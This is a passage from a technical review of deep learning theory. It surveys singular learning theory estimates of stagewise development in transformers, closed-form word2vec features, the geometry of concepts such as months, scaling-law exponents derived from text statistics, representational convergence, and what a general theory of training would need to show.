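where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss is 0.04 higher than at the start, the estimate is 40. In a degenerate region the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimator throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage:

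| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the estimate of λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

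During the stage that began at step 900, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before this was visible in their attention patterns. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression from examples in its prompt and also went through five stages by this measure. During the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The estimate of λ then fell over a long period while the model became worse on unusually large inputs and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Simpler statistics of the loss's curvature did not show the boundaries between stages as clearly.

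Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this method can be used without knowing the mechanism beforehand. But a plateau in λ shows only that something may have changed, and the researchers had to try other measurements to find out what. They do not claim to have found every change, or that other models would go through the same stages.

### A Bayesian theory of gradient descent?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner that updates a distribution over all possible weights as data accumulate. In the formula, n is the number of samples, not training steps. Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point, and it can stay near a poor solution because it has not yet found a way to a better one. Deep linear networks learn in abrupt stages for reasons unrelated to free energy, so abruptness alone is not evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

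Hoogland and colleagues accept that the general connection is not understood, and use the theory as an analogy to decide where to look. They cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders by Zhongtian Chen and others. Under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, the way the autoencoders encoded the data changed abruptly, and the estimated λ changed abruptly at the same time. This is good evidence that the analogy can hold in a network small enough to analyse.

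The stages in which λ falls pose a problem for the theory as well as for its application. In the standard transition, as in the example above, the loss falls and λ rises. A network could also lower its free energy by becoming simpler while its loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

### Checking the estimates at a billion weights

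λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network is not at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimates stay stable if the pull towards w* is strong enough, and that earlier tests recovered sensible values. For larger models, there had been no independent way to check the estimates. Researchers have since applied λ and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. They have also estimated λ for single attention heads to track how the heads specialise.

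Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran such a check on Pythia-1B. They first removed and altered components to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLP layers that predicts closing brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 of the model's heads and MLP layers at 154 points in training.

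The standard sampler was unreliable at this scale. With the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer sampled near the trained model. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended almost entirely on that pull. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to weights that left the predictions almost unchanged, and calculated much of the estimate directly from the curvature of the loss.

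The results were mixed. At the end of training, a sampled estimate of λ ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, since replacing the component's own importance with the typical importance of all components gave almost the same figure.

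The number of directions that the data constrain is closer to what λ is meant to measure. It tracked changes in importance reasonably well for components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for those in it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components gaining influence by growing stronger along directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. They studied one model on one artificial task, which it had learned only partly, getting 59.5% of closing brackets right. If the same holds for other circuits, λ could help date when a circuit first forms but would miss much of its later growth.

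## Predicting features and losses from the statistics of text

Singular learning theory can suggest when a network's structure changes, but only once training has begun. For one simple class of language models, researchers can calculate the learned features before training from how often words occur near each other. Similar statistics help predict how quickly a transformer's loss falls as the amount of training text grows.

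### Word embeddings from word counts

Word2vec, the early method mentioned above, learns one vector for each word, called its embedding. Training increases the dot product z of the vectors for two words that occur near each other, and decreases it for pairs drawn at random. Specifically, it minimises log(1 + e^(−z)) on the nearby pairs and log(1 + e^z) on the random ones.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made this problem solvable with two main approximations. They replaced each curve with a parabola that matches it near z = 0. Let p be the share of nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and let q be the share we would expect if words occurred independently. Apart from constants, the pair then contributes

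p(z²/4 − z) + q(z²/4 + z)

to the loss, which is lowest when z equals

M(i, j) = 2(p − q)/(p + q)

This number is positive for words that occur together more often than chance, negative for words that do so less often, and always between −2 and 2.

Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the vectors cannot match every entry of M. The weight of each pair in the loss affects which entries they match best. The other approximation gives every pair the same weight. Word2vec's usual settings have a roughly similar effect, for instance by skipping many occurrences of very common words. Up to constants, the loss is now ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where each row of W is a word's vector.

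The best d-dimensional solution uses the d leading eigenvectors of M, which are the features the model learns. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per word, and multiplying the list by M scales it by a constant, its eigenvalue.

### A language with four words

Suppose a language has four equally common words, and we count 96 pairs of nearby words:

| | rain | forecast | triangle | polygon |
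|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| forecast | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| triangle | 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| polygon | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

If the words occurred independently, every cell would contain 6. The entry of M for "rain" with itself is therefore 2(10 − 6)/(10 + 6) = 0.5. The entry is 0.29 for "rain" with "forecast" and −0.67 for "rain" with "triangle".

If the starting weights are small, the strength u of a feature with eigenvalue λ follows du/dt = u(λ − u), the same kind of equation as for a mode in a deep linear network. It reaches half its final size at about t = ln(λ/u₀)/λ. With u₀ = 0.001, the four-word language gives:

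| Feature | Eigenvalue | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| Weather against geometry | 2.12 | 3.6 |
| "Rain" against "forecast" | 0.21 | 25 |
| "Triangle" against "polygon" | 0.21 | 25 |
| All four words alike | −0.55 | never |

A model with one dimension would give both weather words the value 0.73 and both geometry words −0.73, so it would never distinguish "rain" from "forecast", however long it trained. A larger model would also fail to distinguish them if training stopped at time 10. The last feature never appears because its eigenvalue is negative, and WWᵀ cannot have a negative eigenvalue. This hardly matters in real text, since nearly half of the eigenvalues for a vocabulary of 10,000 words were non-negative, far more than the 200 dimensions of the embeddings.

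### How well the theory matches word2vec

Unlike the earlier results on linear networks, this one does not assume whitened data. It does assume small starting weights, very small training steps and a single set of vectors, whereas word2vec normally trains two. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues derived the learning order by discarding terms that should be negligible, but they have not yet given a full proof.

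They tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and the approximate model completed 65.1%. Calculating M from the text and extracting its leading eigenvectors, without gradient descent on embeddings, gave 66.3%. An older approach, based on the exact minimum of word2vec's loss with no limit on dimensions, completed only 8.4%. That minimum contains very large negative values for words that rarely occur together, and fitting them uses up the available dimensions.

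The features of word2vec and the approximate model also matched. In both, the top three concerned biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. By the hundredth, the features in both models were no longer easy to interpret. More abstract relations, such as the difference between "went" and "going", were spread over a handful of leading features and many noisy ones.

This is the closest any theory in this field has come to listing a language model's features before training. However, the model is so simple that it gives "degrees" the same vector in a weather report and a geometry lesson. As in the residual stream, a single entry of a vector has no special meaning.

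The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction, in which concepts again correspond to principal components of the text's statistics. With a suitably weighted squared-error loss, the model learned all the components at the same time.

### Why months form a circle

In several language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from M. On Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Shifting both months by the same amount changes little, which is the kind of symmetry that produced waves in modular addition. The coordinates of month m are therefore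 waves too:

a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. If the association faded exponentially over about two months, the first three amplitudes would be roughly in the ratio 1 : 0.62 : 0.44. The researchers estimated the rate of fading from the text, so they did not have to fit the curve to the embeddings.

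The same theory predicts that the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, because years do not repeat in a cycle. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia followed this curve, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about those years, which weakens the symmetry there. For US states, the leading features vary slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The shapes for months, years and states agreed well with the theory. Some of the structure came instead from how Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into digits, so years with the same last digit had similar vectors. The strongest feature for states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

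In word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The theory does not cover this effect of context. Its proofs apply only to word embeddings, but the match with Gemma is evidence that some of the same statistics shape larger models.

The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. In the 2026 study, the researchers set every month-to-month entry of M to zero and recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. If large models behave the same way, deleting the most obvious examples of a concept from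 the training text may not prevent the feature from forming, though nobody has tested this by retraining Gemma.

### Correlated features in superposition

The toy model calculations above assumed independent features, so these correlations also change the account of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had already found in small experiments that correlated features tend to get separate dimensions, and overlap positively when there are too few dimensions. Features that rarely occur together tend to overlap negatively. So even if superposition explains polysemantic neurons, the combination of features in a neuron need not be arbitrary.

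In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and the network has to rebuild the list from a much smaller hidden layer. When "December" appears, its overlap with "Christmas" in the hidden layer raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct because the passage often contains both words. This interference therefore helps, and the ReLU can remove most of the false positives.

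Weight decay favours this arrangement. To store 10,000 words separately enough to filter out interference, a network needs squared weights that sum to about 10,000. A network with 200 hidden numbers that keeps only the main patterns of correlation needs a sum of about 200. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clusters when the hidden layer was small. The clusters weakened with 800 hidden numbers and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

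This complicates the search for features. For example, the network reconstructed the word "Beatles" reasonably well in real passages but almost not at all when it was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A researcher who tested the direction for "Beatles" in isolation could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the word.

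Even in this small network, the geometry depends on the width of the hidden layer as well as on the statistics of the text. As the layer was widened, the months lost their circular arrangement, while Roman numerals kept their order up to larger widths.

A circle can also form when the data contain no such correlations, as in modular addition, where each pair of numbers appears only once. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for the sines and cosines that the network calculates with, replacing over 90% of the embedding's dimensions with their averages, accuracy was still 94%. Removing those directions reduced it to 3%. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the shape alone whether a circle reflects word correlations or a calculation. These experiments used only small networks, and in a large model a circle might reflect both.

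### Scaling laws

A neural scaling law describes how a model's loss falls with more data, more weights or more computing power. With enough of the other two, the loss after training on P tokens is approximately

L(P) = L∞ + A/P^α

where L∞ is the part that no amount of data removes. If α is 0.1, halving the rest of the loss takes about a thousand times as much data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trace the best-known measurements to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the resulting advice on how to spend a training budget in 2022. Developers use such laws to plan large training runs, although the laws are fits to experiments and do not explain the value of α.

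One proposed explanation, from Michaud and colleagues in 2023, is that a model learns many separate skills, or quanta, in order of how often the text requires them. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns any skill after a fixed number of examples. With P tokens, it learns about P^(1/(1+a)) skills. The skills it still lacks account for a loss proportional to

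P^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 0.2, α is about 0.17. A smooth curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden improvements.

If this hypothesis were right, it would give a threshold for each feature. A skill that needs 1,000 examples and occurs once in a million tokens would appear after about a billion tokens. But skills differ in difficulty as well as frequency, and learning a parity of several inputs takes far more examples than learning a function that depends on only one. Theorists have proved versions of the hypothesis for associative memories and for collections of parity tasks, where the theorists define the skills. For ordinary text, the hypothesis does not specify what the skills are.

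A power law in the loss is weak evidence for any one explanation, because several mechanisms can produce it. Cagnetta and colleagues cite one study that found power laws in models trained on random walks, even though the data had no explicit power law, and another that obtained them from superposition.

### Calculating the exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues try to calculate α from two measurements of the text. The correlation between tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens has random noise of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect the correlation only up to a distance of about

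n* = P^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit roughly as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, the loss above the limit falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives α = 0.185. Ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and lowers the excess loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, so α is 0.141.

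The researchers then trained GPT-2-style models on both datasets and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The loss curves were consistent with the predicted exponents. In a more demanding test, the separate loss curves for predictions from n tokens (n = 1, 2 and so on) approximately coincided after rescaling by powers of n, as the theory predicts.

This is an advance over fitting α to the loss curve, but the calculation still depends on trained models. Nobody can count every possible long context, so the researchers estimated γ from the models' losses. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is mostly a property of the text. The assumption of fast learning within n* depends on the architecture, and the researchers expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. In their experiments n* reached only a few tens of tokens, and it is unknown whether the formula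 holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. The formula also does not predict the constants L∞ and A, or how loss depends on model size.

### Why the loss does not identify the features

Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would not determine which features the model has learned. Suppose temperatures and angles each matter on one token in a thousand, and learning either lowers the loss on those tokens by 1. A model that has learned only temperatures and a model that has learned only angles have the same average loss, 0.001 lower than that of a model that has learned neither.

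The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues discards this information early. For each distance between tokens, the correlations form a table with a row and a column for every word, but the theory uses only one number from it, the strength of the largest pattern. That number can show that words 20 tokens back help with prediction, but not whether "forecast" is one of them, or whether the model uses it through a neuron, an attention head or both.

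### Do different models learn the same representations?

If the data largely determine what a model learns, different models should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They reported that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model is trained on text and the other on images. Simon and colleagues count shared representations among the evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible.

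*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from how similarity was measured. Some common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated random vectors. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

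To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the images, repeated the comparison many times, and set the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.6 and the zero point is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images.

The result depended on the measure. One widely used score compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. Another score measures what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement.

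*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about the overall arrangement. The neighbour score ignores exact distances, whereas the global scores depend on them, so the earlier comparison changed both the scale being measured and the use of distances. The paper introduces a global score that also ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each of two models, then counts the links they share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with the models' capacity. When the shared links also had to match in length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The neighbour score behaved in the same way.

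The evidence is therefore stronger that models converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole set, than that they converge on exact distances. We might expect this if correlations in the data shape representations while width, loss and architecture change the details, but neither study tested this explanation. Convergence on which items are related is also a weaker result than finding the same features in different models, because rotating all of a model's vectors preserves neighbours and distances but can change what every entry responds to.

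## What the cases have in common, and what a general theory would have to show

Convergence between models does not by itself explain what any of them learned. The nine cases explain different things, and they differ in how far each explanation reaches:

| Case | What it explains | Where it holds | Predicts before training? | Says what is absent? | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
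| Single neurons | When a neuron is active and what it adds | The texts tested, in one trained model | No | No | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in detail, Kimi K3 in outline |
| Sparse autoencoders | Directions that rebuild a layer's activations | One layer and one dictionary | No | No | GPT-4 |
| Attribution graphs and circuits | How a model reaches an answer or does a task | One prompt or a narrow set of prompts | No | No | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
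| Modular addition | Why neurons learn waves | Mostly two-layer networks, on tasks with an exact symmetry | Yes, but usually not which frequencies | In special cases | Small transformers |
| Deep linear networks | Which patterns a network learns, and when | Networks without a curve σ, mostly with whitened inputs | Yes | Yes | Small simulated networks |
| Parities and staircases | How much training a target needs | Independent inputs and a known target | Yes, apart from constants | Yes, for a stated training procedure | A transformer with 10 million weights |
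| Wide networks and the gradient outer product | Whether features move, and in which directions | Very wide networks, or networks late in training | Whether they move, yes; directions, approximately | Only in the kernel limit | 6.7 billion weights for learning rates, far fewer for directions |
| Induction heads and singular learning theory | When a circuit forms | Transformers trained on text with enough repetition | For induction heads, by a fitted formula | For induction heads, in small models | About 7 billion weights for timing |
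| Statistics of text | Features of word embeddings, and how fast the loss falls | Word2vec-like models, and transformers on two small datasets | Yes for embeddings, partly for the loss | Yes for embeddings | Gemma 2 2B, for the shapes of a few concepts |

The methods that work on the largest models make no predictions before training. Cammarata reports legible neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but found them by inspection. Most accounts that do make predictions cover networks that are thousands of times smaller or have no nonlinearity. µP predicts good learning rates for models with billions of weights, and the formula for induction heads predicts when they will appear, but neither produces a list of features.

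In each of the most exact derivations, theorists found coordinates in which training splits into parts that hardly affect one another. The coordinates are waves for modular addition, singular vectors for linear networks, and eigenvectors of a table of word statistics for embeddings. Each part then follows an equation simple enough to solve. Nobody has found coordinates like these for a transformer trained on text.

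The derivations differ in how much the theorists knew beforehand. Interpretability researchers had found waves and induction heads in trained networks before anyone derived them, and theorists who study parities choose the target themselves. Word embeddings are the most encouraging case because the calculation starts from word counts and produces features that nobody had specified.

### Six requirements

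The gaps in the table suggest six things a general theory would have to provide. This list comes from comparing the cases, not from any one paper, but it overlaps with the goals and open problems in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Simon and colleagues posted in April 2026 and revised in November.

| Requirement | Case that comes closest | Related goal or open problem in Simon and colleagues |
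|---|---|---|
| A definition of a feature that does not depend on the texts researchers use to look for it | Word embeddings, whose features come from the training text | A formal definition of features |
| A rule for which features a network learns, in what order and at what cost | Deep linear networks | Solvable models of deep nonlinear learning; a theory of natural data; a measure of complexity that training minimises; what makes a good optimiser |
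| Grounds for saying that a feature is absent | Parities and staircases | None directly |
| Whether a feature sits in one neuron or many | Modular addition | The formal definition, which should also test the assumption of locality |
| Transfer across seeds, sizes and architectures | The timing of induction heads | Why different models learn similar representations; whether finite networks approximate infinite ones; eliminating hyperparameters |
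| Stated limits | Lazy training, where one number indicates whether the approximation holds | The goal that the theory be "humble" |

Two more of the ten open problems listed by Simon and colleagues are predicting the exponents of scaling laws and understanding the curvature of the loss. Both mainly concern quantities that describe a whole network, so solving either might reveal little about particular features. The researchers expect a theory of training to solve all ten within the next decade.

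### Defining features and circuits

A definition of a feature can refer to the training data, because that data shaped the network, but it should not change with the researcher's choice of test sentences. Current definitions often do, as the BERT study showed. Features found by sparse autoencoders also change with the autoencoder's random seed.

According to Simon and colleagues, theorists agree that a network has learned features only if training changed its hidden activations. This condition rules out some false positives, such as the entries that autoencoders find in random networks. But it is far too weak to serve as a definition, because it does not divide the change in activations into separate features.

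Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. He also argues that when a proposed description is judged by how much it changes the model's output, the same change probably means far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, since a twentieth of the larger model's circuits might be enough to predict most common tokens. The test therefore becomes more lenient as models grow, so good scores for descriptions of large models deserve some suspicion.

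Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them unclear. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with an account that holds in every context. One obstacle is interference: large weights between unrelated features that share the residual stream. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model. These scores still depend on the texts used, so a connection that does nothing in weather reports may matter in a geometry lesson.

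Circuits are even harder to define in a way that fits gradient descent. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) begins with a Darwinian picture in which training selects some circuits and eliminates others, but concludes that this picture takes for granted the difficult part, defining a circuit and its environment. The picture's predictions vary widely with those definitions, and the obvious choices do not seem consistent.

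A small example shows why the choice matters. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights. Suppose circuit A consists of weights 1 and 2, circuit B consists of weights 2 and 3, and the three gradients are 1, 2 and 1. The loss falls at a rate of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The weights in A account for 5 of this, and so do the weights in B. The two add up to 10 because weight 2 is counted twice. Gradient descent determines how weight 2 changes but provides no rule for dividing its contribution of 4 between A and B.

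The essay proposes a partial solution, which is to define circuits as the parts that training selects together. This definition would depend on the training run as well as the finished network. It is easiest to apply where the parts barely overlap, as in modular addition, where most neurons have a single frequency. In language models the same weight often takes part in many circuits, so the argument is a serious objection to any theory that treats circuits as ready-made units, though it does not show that circuits are unreal.

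### Order and cost

Each solvable setting has its own rule for how long a network takes to learn something, and the rules disagree. Most of them say how the waiting time depends on the strength or frequency of a pattern in the data:

| Setting | What the waiting time depends on | Effect of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network with two layers | Strength of the mode | About twice as long |
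| The same network with simplified Muon | Strength of the mode | About 0.7 times as long |
| Word embeddings | Eigenvalue of the feature | About twice as long |
| Modular addition with small starting weights | Size of the wave | About 8 times as long |
| Skills learned in order of frequency (a hypothesis) | Frequency of the skill | Twice as long |

For parities, the number of inputs that a network must find together matters more than strength. With 1,000 inputs in total, raising that number from three to four makes training take about 1,000 times as long. A general rule would have to specify which of these effects dominates when a transformer learns from text.

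Simon and colleagues ask whether deep learning minimises some kind of complexity among the functions that fit the data well. Candidate measures include the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, and the size of the weights. One such measure could replace the separate rules above. But Muon and gradient descent can learn the same patterns in opposite orders, so a measure that depends only on the function could not predict the order for both. The measure would also have to depend on the learning rule, and probably on the starting weights.

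### What "absent" can mean

A claim that a network lacks a feature can have three meanings, and each needs different evidence. The network may be unable to represent the feature, as a linear network cannot represent XOR. It may be able to represent the feature but never learn it under a given training procedure, as when weight decay removes a weak mode. Or it may not have learned the feature yet, as when a network early in training does not yet distinguish canaries from salmon.

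The last of these is enough if nobody trains the model further. But developers often do, and a feature that was about to form could then appear quickly. A useful theory would therefore let us estimate how much more training the feature needs. For the weather neuron, we might find that a model needs about 50,000 examples of temperatures before the feature forms, and that the training text contained 2,000.

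Simon and colleagues don't explicitly mention absence in their goals or open problems, although they want the theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. Claims of absence would matter most in safety, for example the claim that a model has no mechanism for recognising when someone is testing it. So far, theorists can defend such claims only when they know the target or the statistics of the data exactly.

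### One neuron or many, one network or all

Simon and colleagues think it is nearly hopeless to track individual weights in practical networks. They expect theories to describe averages and other coarse statistics, as mean-field theory describes the whole population of neurons. Such a theory could predict that some neuron will respond to temperatures in nearly every training run, or that the response will usually be spread over about twenty neurons, but it would not predict which neurons.

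For most of the solved cases, the theory cannot even predict whether a feature will occupy one neuron or many. In linear networks and word embeddings, rotating the hidden axes doesn't change the result, and different sets of neurons can give the same gradient outer product. Modular addition is the exception, because its theorems predict that each neuron will settle on one frequency. A theory that predicts how many neurons a feature occupies would probably have to include the curve σ, because σ fixes the axes.

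Whether neuron-level explanation must remain local depends partly on how widely readable neurons occur. In Cammarata's retrained image network, later design improvements made nearly all the last-layer neurons readable. If modern architectures reliably produce readable neurons, a theory of training should explain why. That claim would be general because it covers many networks, even though the description of each neuron is local.

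The best reply for the view that explanations are local is that such a regularity doesn't make any particular description of one network true of another. Cammarata himself recommends treating neurons and circuits differently according to their depth and role. That is good advice for studying one network, but it doesn't settle how much of the work researchers would have to redo for the next.

Simon and colleagues also cite evidence of transfer from diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. Models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same noise, according to one finding they cite. They also cite studies that matched individual neurons across networks. The image result is much weaker evidence about features than the neuron result, because two models can compute almost the same function by different internal steps, as the Clock and Pizza networks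 did.

Many theorists explain transfer between sizes with what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather simulation approximates continuous air with a grid of points. Larger networks would then differ from smaller ones mainly in having smaller errors. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis. It is still a heuristic belief without a precise statement, and it fits awkwardly with some of the evidence on features. For example, the months lost their circular arrangement in a small network as its hidden layer grew wider.

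A general theory also needs to state when it applies, because several existing theories describe the same networks under incompatible assumptions. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) calls the field a family of partly overlapping programmes and lists what each theory controls, assumes and leaves out. For example, a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network reaches a low loss without explaining how it learns features. Such theorems can form a general theory only if we also know which of their assumptions a given language model meets.

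### A physics to interpretability's biology

Simon and colleagues argue that learning mechanics, their name for a theory of training, is already emerging. They point to five kinds of progress: solvable settings, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

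One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the loss along one direction is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. This shrinks θ only if h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ changes sign and its size grows by half every step.

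When typical networks are trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Above that level the weights oscillate, and the growing oscillations push them towards flatter regions, which stops the sharpness from rising further. Theorists have used this mechanism to predict the path of the weights, and the predictions closely match experiments. This result is impressive for realistic networks, but sharpness is a single number, and how it affects the features a network learns is still an open problem.

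Simon and colleagues set seven goals for learning mechanics. The theory should be fundamental, starting from the equations of training; mathematical; predictive; comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights in one picture; intuitive; useful to engineers; and humble about where it fails. They do not want it to describe everything, which they compare to drawing a map as detailed as the world. The theory of deep linear networks is fundamental and mathematical, and µP is useful, but no theory yet meets all seven goals.

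They see interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. Interpretability can deal with meaning but is mostly qualitative. Learning mechanics would be quantitative but too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, since nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. Simon made a similar point about the brain to Imbue, an AI company that supports this research, saying that quantum physics alone could hardly explain thought but that no one could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

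A theory of training could test interpretability's four working assumptions, and interpretability gives theorists phenomena to explain, as it did with induction heads and waves. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will explain where the parts found by interpretability came from, as evolution did for the parts studied in biology.

The comparison with evolution also suggests that even a successful theory might be limited. Evolutionary theory explains how adaptations arise and spread, but nobody could have used it to predict giraffes. Likewise, learning mechanics could meet all seven goals and explain why features form without producing a list of a language model's features or answering the question about the weather neuron.

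### Objections to a theory of training

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that the practical success of deep learning is recent. They also argue that this success has revealed new regularities to explain, and that many more researchers now work on the problem. In the interview with Imbue, Simon added that methods for training large models have become fairly standard and reproducible, which makes them easier to study.

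These replies explain why past failure should not count for much, but they do not show that success is likely. Successful predictions are better evidence. Theorists predicted how the share of the addition table a network needs falls as the table grows, and estimated how quickly the loss would fall on two sets of texts. Many of the other results explain what experimenters had already seen. Predicting an unknown feature of a language model and then finding it would be more persuasive than another derivation of waves.

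A second objection is that the systems theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that the gap will take considerable time to close. Meanwhile, they expect theories of small pieces, which they call "local theories", to be useful, and cite scaling laws, rules for adjusting learning rates, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. These theories are local in a different sense from interpretability's accounts, because they apply to many networks but cover only one aspect of each. Those that have proved useful in large models so far are mostly about how to train the models, and much less about what the models represent.

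Others argue that the field mainly needs a theory of data, because a network's abilities must reflect some structure in its training data. Simon and colleagues think theories of data and of learning are both necessary, and the cases support this view. Changing the training text changes the eigenvectors that a word-embedding model learns. Changing the learning rule while keeping the data fixed can reverse the order of learning, so a theory of data alone could not predict that order.

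The theory of data is probably the less developed half. Simon and colleagues suspect that networks learn from a small set of statistics, and ask which ones. Each solved case uses a different set: singular values for linear networks, the number of inputs to combine for parities, counts of nearby words for embeddings, and two exponents for the scaling of the loss. No one has shown how to combine these into one description of text that would predict what a transformer learns.

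The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems.

The prediction about breakthroughs is the weakest of these replies. AI already does part of the experimental work in interpretability, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues. Several problems in learning theory, such as the conjecture about leap complexity, are stated precisely, so AI systems that prove theorems can work on them directly.

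Proofs would not remove the main obstacles, however. A computer-checked proof of the leap conjecture would settle how long two-layer networks take to learn certain functions of independent inputs, but it would not bring the theory any closer to covering language models. There is also nothing to prove about features until someone proposes a definition of one, and only experiments on trained networks can show whether the definition fits. AI may well find and test such a definition too, but its success in mathematics is only indirect evidence that it will.

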